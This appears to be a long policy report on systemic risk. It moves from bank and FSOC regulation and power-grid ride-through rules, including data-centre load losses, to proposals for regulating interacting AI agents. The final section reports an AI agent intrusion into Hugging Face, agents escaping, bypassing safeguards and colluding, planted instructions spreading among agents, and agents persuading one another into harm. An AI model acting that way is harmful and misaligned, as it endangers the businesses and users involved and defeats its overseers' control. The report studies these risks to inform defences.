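Higher microprudential requirements can also reduce composition failures. If the bank in the earlier example had equity of 10 instead of 5 and a limit of ten times its equity, a loss of 1 would force it to sell only 9 instead of 19. Nobody would need to know what other banks were doing. Kress and Zhang agree that the reforms made the system safer, but they worry that the label makes the work look finished, and they argue that it helped the first Trump administration weaken the rules.

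But more equity would not have revealed the overlapping loans to Archegos. For such cases, Kress and Zhang want supervisors to look for exposures that many firms share and to run stress tests that include firms' effects on one another. They also prefer a single American regulator for financial stability.

Experts disagree about how far to separate oversight of the financial system from supervision of individual firms. Brunnermeier and colleagues would give the first job to central banks and the second to a separate agency, since the two require different skills. Toronto Centre, a training body, argues in *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy* that supervisors of individual firms have to be closely involved in both. Archegos suggests why their involvement matters, since the information about each loan was in a different bank's files.

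### Firms or activities?

If lending moves outside the banks, regulators can supervise a large nonbank firm, such as an insurer, like a bank, or they can write rules for a risky activity that apply to everyone who engages in it. In the US, the first approach is called *designation*. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), created in 2010, can designate a firm by a two-thirds vote that includes its chair, the Treasury secretary. The Federal Reserve then supervises the firm.

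FSOC designated four firms, including the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. The judge found that FSOC had promised in its 2012 guidance to consider how vulnerable a firm was to financial distress, but had not done so for MetLife. The judge also found that FSOC had assumed large losses without estimating them properly and had ignored the cost to MetLife of being supervised. The government appealed but later dropped the case. The other three firms also lost their designations, and FSOC has designated no firms for over a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

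The council has since changed its approach with each change of administration.

| Year | FSOC's position |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Deal with activities first, and designate a firm only if the benefits justify the costs |
| 2023 | Designate a firm without trying activities first or making a cost-benefit analysis |
| 2026 (proposed) | Return to the approach of 2019, with some additions |

FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) took effect in January 2024. In March 2026, FSOC proposed to replace it in *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). Under the proposal, a firm would have to threaten "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the 2023 test was only whether events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. FSOC would also have to assess how likely the firm is to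 get into serious difficulty. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) connects this requirement and the cost-benefit test to the MetLife judgment.

The estimate of how likely a firm is to fail could decide most cases. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion. If the chance of failure is 1 in 500 each year, preventing it is worth up to $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in 5,000, preventing it is worth only $100 million a year, and designation may cost more than that. Officials rarely have enough data to tell these probabilities apart, so a company could readily challenge their estimate in court.

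Rules for activities treat competitors equally, and they can deal with a crowd of small firms that behave alike, none of which would be worth designating. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such firms "systemic in a herd". ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the investment fund industry, welcomes the approach. The industry has an interest in it because it makes designation of a fund company less likely.

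The main weakness is that FSOC can only recommend such rules to other agencies, and some activities may fall under no agency. The 2026 proposal would let the council notify a regulator of a risk and ask for a written reply by a deadline, but the regulator could still decline to act. In its 2023 guidance, the council wanted to be free to respond to a threat from any source.

Designation is also limited, because it subjects one firm to closer supervision. Kress and Zhang therefore class it as mainly microprudential, even though a council responsible for the whole system makes the decision. Using both methods would cover more cases than using either alone, since a single large insurer and a thousand similar funds pose different problems.

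In July 2026, FSOC was still considering public comments on the proposal (FSOC, 2026), and *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on it at the September meeting.

### AI traders and bank runs

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI agents could amplify market swings and cash shortages when they respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The warning covers trading, payments and investment services.

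In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could speed up financial crises. When trouble starts, each firm has to decide whether to keep its assets or sell them. Keeping them is best if everyone else does, but if others are going to sell, it is best to sell first. Human managers may take days to decide, which gives the authorities time to calm them. AI systems can reach the same decision almost at once, so a crisis that used to develop over days or weeks might take minutes or hours. The same systems could make markets calmer in ordinary times, and a long quiet period would then be little evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

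Some experimental evidence suggests that AI traders will not always follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave language models a trading task previously used to study herding in people. The models relied on their own information more than people did and copied others less. But when the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the crowd when that was profitable, and a bank would probably give its trading agents such an instruction. The task also left out the forced sales that made 2008 so destructive, and even an agent that never copies anyone would have to sell if its bank exceeded its limit.

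The proposed remedies mostly adapt existing tools. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's financial stability board, suggests adjusting trading halts and requirements for capital and cash, and making it clearer where firms use AI. Danielsson and Uthemann put more weight on speed. They want the authorities to have their own AI systems, linked directly to those of private firms, and to set up emergency lending that starts automatically. Automatic lending could stop a run before officials could meet, but banks that counted on it might take greater risks.

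### Shared suppliers and AI stress tests

Many financial firms buy AI from the same few companies, but one bank's contracts don't show this shared exposure. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a third of AI uses came from outside suppliers. The three most common suppliers accounted for 73 per cent of the cloud providers firms named and 44 per cent of the model providers. The two authorities have since carried out a fourth survey, reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

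Regulators have begun to supervise the suppliers directly. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, European authorities identify technology companies that the financial sector depends on and can inspect them. The first list, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It included no company whose main business was developing AI models. Britain has a similar law, under which the Treasury chooses the suppliers.

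The European authorities can recommend that a supplier make changes but cannot order it to. If the supplier refuses, national authorities can tell banks to stop using it. This could itself cause widespread disruption if most banks need the supplier, as could suspending a widely used AI model. The threat to cut off a supplier is more credible if banks have already arranged an alternative.

British plans for testing AI are at an early stage. A parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026, and the Bank of England was considering one in October, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November the Bank confirmed that its 2027 operational resilience test would include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). That test examines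 how firms would cope with sophisticated cyberattacks and the resulting loss of services. The authorities are also preparing an exercise in coordinating their own response to several simultaneous attacks.

Supervisors could test whether trading agents at different banks would all sell together, which a cyberattack test would not show. They could ask each bank to run its agent through a simulated fall in prices, then add up the sales across banks, calculate the new price and have the banks run their agents again. The Bank of England used a similar method with human managers in 2023 and 2024, but its two rounds may be too few for agents that can react many times a minute.

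## How do power grids combine equipment rules with rules for the whole network?

Power grids combine equipment rules with rules for the whole network more closely than roads or banks do. An operator watches the whole network and can give orders, and planners prepare for the loss of any large part of it. Engineers also study the network to decide what each device must withstand. This practice spread after solar equipment that complied with the equipment rules had put grids at risk. Data centres now cause a similar problem, and American regulators are still writing the rules for them.

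### Keeping supply and demand equal

Wires do not store electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. Most stations have heavy machines that spin in step with one another. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If one station fails, the machines at the other stations at first supply the missing power from the energy of their rotation, which slows them down. If many customers disconnect, the machines speed up.

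The frequency starts to change at a rate, in hertz per second, of

*r* = *f* × *P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the gap between supply and demand in megawatts (MW), and *S* is the total capacity of the spinning machines. *H* is the number of seconds the machines could supply their full output from the energy of their rotation alone. In a 50 Hz grid with *S* = 300,000 MW and *H* = 5 seconds, the sudden loss of 3,000 MW makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz per second. Without any response, it would reach 49.8 Hz after four seconds. Power stations disconnect to protect themselves if the frequency moves too far from normal, which makes a shortage worse. Continental European grids therefore start cutting off groups of customers automatically at 49 Hz.

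A *system operator* tries to keep the grid well away from that point. PJM, for example, runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C. It forecasts demand, decides which power stations should run and keeps some capacity in reserve. In an emergency it can order a station to change its output or a utility to cut off customers.

The grid operator, PJM, has to meet standards too. If supply and demand in its area differ by more than a set limit, PJM has 30 minutes to correct the imbalance. Nobody could check whether PJM meets this standard by testing a power station, because the balance depends on all the stations and customers together.

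### Surviving the loss of any one part

Suppose that three identical lines bring electricity into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 MW. An inspector who examined them one by one might conclude that the city can import 3,000 MW. But if one line failed while all three were full, its share would move to the other two, which would overload and disconnect as well. The operator therefore has to limit the total to 2,000 MW. For *n* identical lines that can each carry *c*, the limit is

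(*n* − 1) × *c*

Under the N−1 rule, a grid must be able to lose any single large element, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit, without overloading the rest. After a loss, the operator has to rearrange the network so that it can survive another. In this example, the rule leaves a third of the lines' capacity unused on an ordinary day.

The N−1 rule protects well against contagion but less well against common exposure. Planners study some multiple failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers, but thousands of small devices with the same setting do not look like a single large element until they all switch off.

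### How American standards became binding

On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees within about 40 minutes, though none was carrying more than its rated load. The alarm software at the utility, FirstEnergy, had failed without the control room noticing, so the operators did not know they had to relieve the remaining lines. Shortly after 4 pm, another major line disconnected and the failures spread out of control. Within minutes, about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no electricity.

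The industry's own reliability council had already written standards for such a situation, but compliance was voluntary. A U.S.-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several of them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress did this in 2005, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007.

The council's successor is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation. Its drafting teams, mostly industry engineers, write a standard. Utilities, power producers, large customers and others then vote on it, and it normally needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. NERC's independent board adopts the standard and sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can approve it or send it back. NERC and FERC can both enforce an approved standard.

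FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject by a deadline, as it did for data centres in its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026). FERC cannot write the standard itself, so the industry has more influence over the text than carmakers have over a federal brake test.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

From the mid-2000s, German connection rules required small solar systems to switch off as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This made sense for a single system, because a high frequency means that the grid has too much power, and switching off promptly also reduces the danger that panels keep a wire live while a crew repairs it.

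By about 2011, Germany had some 9,000 MW of solar panels with this setting. Continental Europe's grid kept 3,000 MW in reserve for sudden losses, enough to replace two of its largest generating units. On a sunny day, a rise in frequency to 50.2 Hz could have cut off up to three times as much power as the reserve could replace, almost at once, and turned a surplus into a severe shortage. With the numbers in the earlier example, losing 9,000 MW would make the frequency fall by 0.15 Hz per second.

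Such a rise was possible. In November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part went above 51 Hz. The split happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing, and Germany had far fewer panels at the time.

The rule was at fault because it made every inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's current for the grid, shut off at the same threshold. Every inverter could have passed its test and the grid would still have been at risk. Stricter enforcement would have increased the danger, because an inverter that ignored the rule would have kept running.

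Under new German rules, inverters reduce their output gradually. Above 50.2 Hz, a system that was producing *P* has to cut its output to

*P* × (1 − 0.4 × (*f* − 50.2))

where *f* is now the actual frequency. At 50.7 Hz it still produces 80 per cent of *P*. In 2012 the government also ordered the conversion of about 315,000 existing systems. Some inverters could not reduce their output gradually, so technicians gave them different switch-off points, which had much the same effect across the whole country. Estimates put the cost at between €65 million and €175 million, which electricity customers paid through grid charges and the levy for renewable energy.

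### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath power lines in southern California and repeatedly caused short circuits. The grid's protective equipment isolated each one correctly. But after one short circuit, solar plants across the region cut their output by almost 1,200 MW, even though none had lost its connection to the grid.

NERC and the western regional reliability organisation traced about 700 MW of the lost output to the way inverters measured frequency. The short circuit briefly distorted the current's wave, and inverters that judged the frequency from a tiny part of that wave calculated a value below 57 Hz and immediately switched off. The true frequency never fell below about 59.8 Hz. Most of the remaining loss came from inverters that paused because the voltage was low.

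A reliability standard already included a curve showing when a plant's protective settings must not disconnect it. Outside the curve, the standard allowed a plant to disconnect, but many manufacturers and owners had read this as a requirement. A laboratory test with a clean wave would not have revealed a problem.

Manufacturers added a short delay before an inverter reacts to an abnormal frequency. When another California fire caused short circuits in October 2017, no false frequency reading caused a solar plant to disconnect. The region still lost about 900 MW because inverters paused at low voltage or reacted to very brief voltage spikes. The delay had removed one cause of the losses, but the grid still lacked a general requirement for plants to keep producing.

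### Deriving a device's rule from the network

*Ride-through* is equipment's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. To decide how much ride-through a device needs, engineers simulate each fault that the grid is supposed to survive. They record how far the voltage and frequency move, and for how long, at the places where devices connect.

Suppose a short circuit pulls the voltage at a nearby solar plant down to 30 per cent of normal. The main switches isolate the fault within 0.05 seconds, but if one of them sticks, a backup needs 0.2 seconds. A plant that disconnects after 0.1 seconds would be safe in itself but could make the loss of power much larger if a switch stuck. The engineers therefore add a margin and require every plant to stay connected at that voltage for, say, 0.25 seconds. They then run the simulation again with plants that follow this rule, to check that the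 grid survives.

The result is a product rule derived from the needs of the whole system, like a limit on how much each car may amplify a slowdown. A laboratory can apply the voltage dip to a single device and see whether it stays on, so the rule is as simple to enforce as an ordinary product standard. The same method might work for AI agents. But the 0.25-second figure depends on the network and may have to change when the network does, so somebody has to keep studying the network as a whole.

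### Data centres that leave together

In July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line in Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres. The line's switches automatically tried to restore it, as they should after a fault that may be temporary, and each attempt caused another short dip in voltage. NERC's investigators counted six dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had backup systems that switched them to their own generators after three dips within a minute and kept them there until somebody switched them back.

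Customers' protective systems, not the utilities' equipment, disconnected all of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand that the grid lost, according to POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*.

Switching to batteries when the voltage dips protects a data centre well. Under the computer industry's voltage guideline, equipment only has to survive a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, but even a well-handled fault on a transmission line can last about 50. Batteries cover the gap, and repeated dips may mean that a longer power cut is coming. The owner has good reason to switch early, since the customers' computing continues and the grid operator has to deal with the surplus power.

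A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes two waves in the July event. At 7:56 am a mechanical failure put a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centres that had been using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The event therefore combined common exposure, since many sites had similarly sensitive settings, with contagion from one group to another.

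*Large Load Risk* (Henry) puts the loss of demand at roughly 3,000 MW. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts it at about 3,800 MW, almost 4 per cent of PJM's total demand at the time. Adding the two waves gives slightly more, probably because other demand was changing too. The frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM ordered power stations to reduce their output and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. The data centres returned within half an hour.

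This was a near miss, and the grid suffered no serious harm. The utility, Dominion, suspects that badly tightened bolts caused a connection on the line to overheat. According to its preliminary findings, the protective equipment worked as designed and isolated the fault each time within two or three cycles, or 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. The N−1 rule covers the loss of one such line, but it did not cover that loss followed by the disconnection of customers who together used as much power as two or three large nuclear reactors produce.

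A future loss could be larger. The two main clusters in Northern Virginia have peak demands of about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, and both lost customers in July. Utility Dive also lists four losses in Ireland between 2022 and 2025, which grew from 74 MW to 387 MW. Ireland has a much smaller grid, so each megawatt lost there has a larger effect on the frequency.

### The alert of May 2026

NERC had seen the danger before the July event. On 4 May it issued an alert of its highest level, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). An earlier survey had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which NERC calls *computational loads*. The alert sets out seven actions for these companies:

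1. Collect detailed data on each site, including its backup settings, and use them in models of the grid.
2. Study how much computing load an area can take, and which faults could make many sites leave together.
3. Study a site again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use, such as from cryptocurrency to AI training.
4. Test each new site before it starts normal operation, if possible with the voltage 10 per cent too high and too low.
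5. Make sure that ordinary faults do not cut data centres off, and work with their owners on better ride-through.
6. Install recorders that show how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Set up direct communication, so that operators can give data centres instructions in an emergency.

The second action would fill the gap in the N−1 rule, because planners would treat the disconnection of a whole cluster as a possible result of one fault. The first action makes this possible, because planners cannot predict that 60 data centres will disconnect after the third dip unless they know that the centres' backup systems are set to trigger after three dips. The banks that lent to Archegos lacked the same kind of information.

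The companies had to report by 3 August on what they were doing, but they did not have to carry out the actions. The alert itself rules out penalties for failing to do so, although NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes them as actions that companies "must implement". NERC had to address the alert to utilities and grid operators because it had no authority over data centres, which were ordinary customers under its rules.

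### Making data centres a regulated class

To change this, NERC plans to register the owners and operators of large computing sites, who would then have to follow its standards. In May it was considering a threshold of 20 MW, but by August it had raised this to 50 MW, for sites connected at 100 kV or more. Like the revenue thresholds in state AI laws, this one leaves a gap, because a hundred sites of 40 MW each would together use more power than PJM lost in July, yet none of their owners would have to register.

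Three new standards accompany the plan, NERC (2026) announced in August. They cover the studies and data needed before a site connects, communication during operation, and how protective settings are coordinated with the grid. FERC had ordered NERC to submit the first standards by 31 December 2026 because it wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could offer.

The standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), but still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC had aimed for its board to adopt them in December, but it was already submitting a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards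 were not yet binding in early December.

The first phase of standards also leaves out the most important requirement, a minimum for ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027 (Wharton). Even after FERC approves these first standards, a data centre could meet all of them and still disconnect after a short dip.

### What a data centre would have to withstand

Some regions have moved faster. PJM submitted its own proposal to FERC in November. A September draft from PJM (2026) would require large computing sites to stay connected for at least the following times.

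| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| Above 120% | None |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| Below 50% | 0.25 seconds |

The last row gives the grid at least five times as long as Dominion's equipment needed to isolate the July fault. A site could still protect its computers with batteries and use less power from the grid during a voltage dip, but it would have to return to more than 90 per cent of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering.

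*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) compares this with rules elsewhere. A draft from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, allows one second for the return, Texas allows two, and Irish operators have proposed half a second. Such differences are expected if each rule comes from the needs of a particular network, but they inconvenience a company that wants to build the same data centre everywhere. NERC's experts have suggested the Texas rule as a national minimum, which regions could tighten if their own studies justified it.

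Dominion's switches may try several times to restore a line, so its rule requires a data centre to ride through at least six attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. A backup system that can ride through only three would not meet this requirement.

Existing sites are harder to regulate. Texas exempts many that were already operating, or had signed a connection agreement, before 14 November 2025. This is fair to owners who followed the rules of the time, but the exempt sites can still disconnect at the same time. Germany instead converted its old solar systems, at a much higher cost than if the first rule had been right. David Souder, who runs system operations at PJM, says of data centres that "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system".

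Data centres' return to the grid also needs a rule. If power stations had reduced their output and 3,800 MW of demand then came back within a second, the surplus would become a shortage. PJM plans to set limits in early 2027 on how quickly data centres may change their consumption.

### Slow rules, written with the industry

In July 2025, almost nine years after Blue Cut, FERC approved a binding standard that requires large solar and wind plants to ride through disturbances. PJM had introduced voluntary guidelines for such plants in 2019. NERC has delivered other standards for inverters in stages, with the last due in November 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. Data centres can multiply within a few years, so a process this long leaves many of them outside the rules.

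Part of the delay comes from giving the industry a vote, because companies can reject a standard that would cost them money. The ride-through standard for inverters failed repeatedly until NERC's board used a special power in 2024 to move it forward. A standard for protecting power stations against cold weather also struggled to pass, and RTO Insider's *CIP-012-2* reports that the board's chair warned that the board might have to intervene if the draft failed another ballot. Consultation adds more work. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) reports that NERC received over 800 comments on a nonbinding draft guideline for large loads.

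Yet the industry also knows about physical limits that a regulator might miss. Some offshore wind farms send their power ashore through direct-current cables, with equipment that burns off surplus energy as heat during a fault. This equipment can absorb only so much heat, so a requirement to ride through many voltage dips in quick succession could exceed its limit. Mali and Davis (2026), in *Reliability Compliance Update*, describe a draft exception for these plants. Without such advice, regulators might require something no manufacturer can build. It is difficult to tell a real limit from a requirement that is merely expensive to meet, but FERC's deadlines at least prevent that argument from going on indefinitely.

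### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds at 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April 2025, despite binding rules and a powerful system operator. Full recovery took until the following morning.

The cause was excessive voltage. Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place, and local equipment has to control it by supplying or absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Twice in the half-hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. The operators calmed the swings, partly by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these steps also raised the voltage. Power plants in southern Spain then began to disconnect. Each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect,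 until the grid collapsed.

The Spanish government's inquiry found faults on several sides. The system operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional power plants to help control the voltage that day. One became unavailable the evening before, and the operator did not replace it. Several of the remaining plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Some plants elsewhere disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. Red Eléctrica and the power companies have since blamed each other.

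Stricter checks on individual plants would have helped with the early disconnections and the missing reactive power. But some equipment did little to help even though it followed the rules. Spanish wind and solar plants generally had to keep a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, so they did not absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. That rule had caused few problems when conventional plants supplied most of the electricity and controlled the voltage.

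The voltage limits for the network were also too close to those for its equipment. Spain allowed a normal voltage of up to 435 kV on its 400 kV lines, compared with 420 kV in most of continental Europe. Plants could disconnect at about 440 kV, which left a margin of only about 5 kV, whereas the lower ceiling would have left about 20 kV.

In June 2025, Spain's regulator approved rules that let wind and solar plants adjust their reactive power to control voltage. Red Eléctrica had proposed such a change years earlier.

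## What would regulation of interacting AI systems consist of?

Researchers have proposed tracing AI agents to their owners, testing agents in groups, building in ways to halt them, requiring buffers like those banks must hold, and limiting how many agents may depend on one model. Almost none of this was law by late 2026. Tracing and group testing could begin with voluntary agreements. The other proposals need someone with the authority to stop agents or restrict a popular model, and nobody has that authority over AI as a whole.

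### Number plates for agents

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in one of its tests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the agent's owner was identified only when the two investigations connected, because Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the attack traffic to the responsible company and ask it to intervene.

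In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared technical systems outside the agents to deal with such problems. They compare training a model to training a driver, and these outside systems to traffic lights and roundabouts. One such system is *identity binding*, which verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity does not have to be public.

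Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed version from a workshop in August 2026. The owner would register the agent with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier for it. A shop would see only the identifier, but if the agent caused harm, the shop could ask the registry to trace the owner. Checking would be optional. A shop might ignore identifiers for a small purchase, while a bank might demand proof that the agent was authorised to make a large transfer.

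The registry would also hold a profile of each agent, including an "agent bill of materials" that lists the model it runs on. Hadfield and colleagues want this mainly to help others decide whether to trust the agent, but a registry could also use it to reveal shared risks by counting how many agents in a marketplace run on the same model, a number no single seller knows. If there were several registries, someone would have to combine their counts.

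Criminals will either leave their agents unregistered or steal somebody else's identifier, so the system works only if enough businesses turn unidentified agents away. Chan and colleagues note that this is hard for a business that also deals with ordinary software, which has no identifiers. Agents can also copy themselves, split or merge, so a registry would have to record which agent came from which. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a protocol in which the victim sends a request based on the interaction it observed, and the responsible company uses that request to find the run that caused the harm. Agents would not have to identify themselves continuously.

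An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent but not whether the agent is safe. Certificates could fill this gap, but a careless certifier attracts the businesses that most need a certificate to look respectable. The company TRUSTe, for example, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and one study that Chan and colleagues cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

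### Regular reports on agents in use

Hadfield and colleagues also suggest that AI companies publish a *model deployment card* every quarter. Companies already publish reports when they release a model, but these rely mainly on pre-release tests. A deployment card would record what happened after release, such as attempts to bypass safeguards, agents' attempts to escape, and signs of collusion between agents. Companies already have most of this data, so the cost should be modest. One company could start voluntarily, and others might then feel pressure to follow.

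The cards would help most with problems that are too rare to show up in tests. If an agent tries something dangerous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but a company whose agents carry out ten million tasks in a quarter should see about ten cases. Each company would report on its own models, so if one company's buying agents and another's selling agents drove up prices together, the problem might not appear on either card. Quarterly reports would also come far too late to stop an incident in progress.

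### Testing agents in groups

A joint test can find misunderstandings between agents that each work well alone. Reid and colleagues give the example of a data field called "deadline", which one company's agent might interpret as the day a parcel leaves the warehouse and another's as the day it arrives. Neither agent would report an error. Once the test reveals the problem, the companies can agree on a definition, and an examiner can check each new agent against it separately.

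Reid and colleagues propose that companies sharing a platform agree to take part in such tests, and that the platform provide a protected copy of itself for running them. The tests should include attacks in which testers deliberately compromise one agent. A risk assessment of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow.

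Group tests can also produce numerical limits for single agents, much as grid engineers derive ride-through rules from a study of the network. Suppose tests show that a compromised agent sends malicious instructions to 20 others. To keep each initial failure from leading to more than two failures on average, including the first, *R*, the number of further failures per failure, must not exceed 0.5. Each agent may then obey at most 0.5/20, or 2.5 per cent, of the malicious instructions it receives. An examiner could send each agent 1,000 such instructions and reject it if it obeyed more than 25. If the marketplace later let agents contact 40 others, that limit would have to fall to about 12.

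This calculation has to include every route by which a failure can spread. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, distinguish a technical route, such as a shared password, from persuasion, in which one agent talks another into something harmful. In one of their simulations, the technical route alone gives an *R* of 0.8, so outbreaks die out, and the network would pass a security test that covered only passwords and software. Persuasion adds 0.4, bringing *R* to 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold then reaches 31 per cent of the agents.

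The main difficulties with joint tests are getting competitors to take part and keeping the results up to date. A company might submit a more cautious version of its agent than the one it sells, and any company can change its model the week after the test. On the open internet, nobody is in a position to organise a joint test.

### Slowing and stopping agents

A speed limit can give people time to react. Suppose malicious instructions spread among shopping agents, each compromised agent sends ten messages a minute, and one message in ten succeeds. The number of compromised agents doubles every minute, so one becomes 1,024 after ten minutes. If the marketplace allows each agent only one message a minute, the number grows by 10 per cent a minute, and staff who need ten minutes to notice the problem would find only two or three compromised agents. The limit would also make honest agents work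 ten times more slowly.

To apply such a limit, a business has to tell agents apart from people. Chan and colleagues propose *agent channels*, separate entrances to an online service for agents. In an emergency, the business could close the agents' entrance and keep serving human customers. An agent could still pretend to be a person, so they suggest making the agent channel more attractive, for example by allowing more requests per minute than the human entrance does. A strict limit on the agent channel would remove that incentive and drive agents back to the human entrance.

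A complete halt is riskier. It can stop an agent after it has paid for a flight but before it has booked the hotel. Agents that expect a halt may also rush to act before it starts, as Chinese investors seem to have done in 2016. Chan and colleagues want businesses to develop ways to undo agents' actions, which would make a halt less harmful.

Regulation could also target payments. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transaction agents can make and freezing accounts linked to agents that are out of control. Banks and payment companies could do this without controlling the agents. But if the limits are too strict, agents may move to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse and nobody has to show identification. Hadfield and colleagues therefore also suggest training agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person has explicitly authorised them.

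Partitions limit how far a problem can spread. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a network with an *R* of 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches 80 per cent of the agents. Dividing the network into two isolated parts reduces this to 40 per cent, and 16 parts reduce it to 5 per cent. Partitioning protects against an accident that starts in one place, but an attacker who gets into all 16 parts can still reach 80 per cent. Full isolation would also make a marketplace much less useful, since buyers in a network of 16 parts could deal with only a sixteenth of the sellers. It is more practical to separate agents' passwords and permissions and still let them trade, although agents can then persuade one another across the boundaries.

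### Buffers that grow with exposure

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the rules that make banks with riskier assets hold more equity. The scheme is for AI systems that leading developers use internally, which product laws barely reach. A government coordinator would collect reports from the companies and look for patterns, such as the same trick getting past the safeguards of two companies' models. It would also calculate a score for each model:

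exposure = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1, measured against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry.

Mehta's example is a research agent whose model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Its autonomy is 0.70, because it has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot put code into use by itself. Its reach is 0.15. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that supplies other systems. The score is

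3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so the agent seems to fall below it. But the company has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so the coordinator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the agent in the top tier. Mehta intends this to penalize secrecy. Disclosing the tools would not have been enough to avoid the top tier, because even with autonomy settled at 0.70, a reach of 0.25 gives 5.25 × 10²⁵. The company would also have to clarify how far the agent's influence extends.

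A model in the top tier needs 1,000 hours of testing by people who try to make it misbehave. Hours count for less if the testers depend on the company or have limited access to the model.

| Testers | Hours worked | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
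| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

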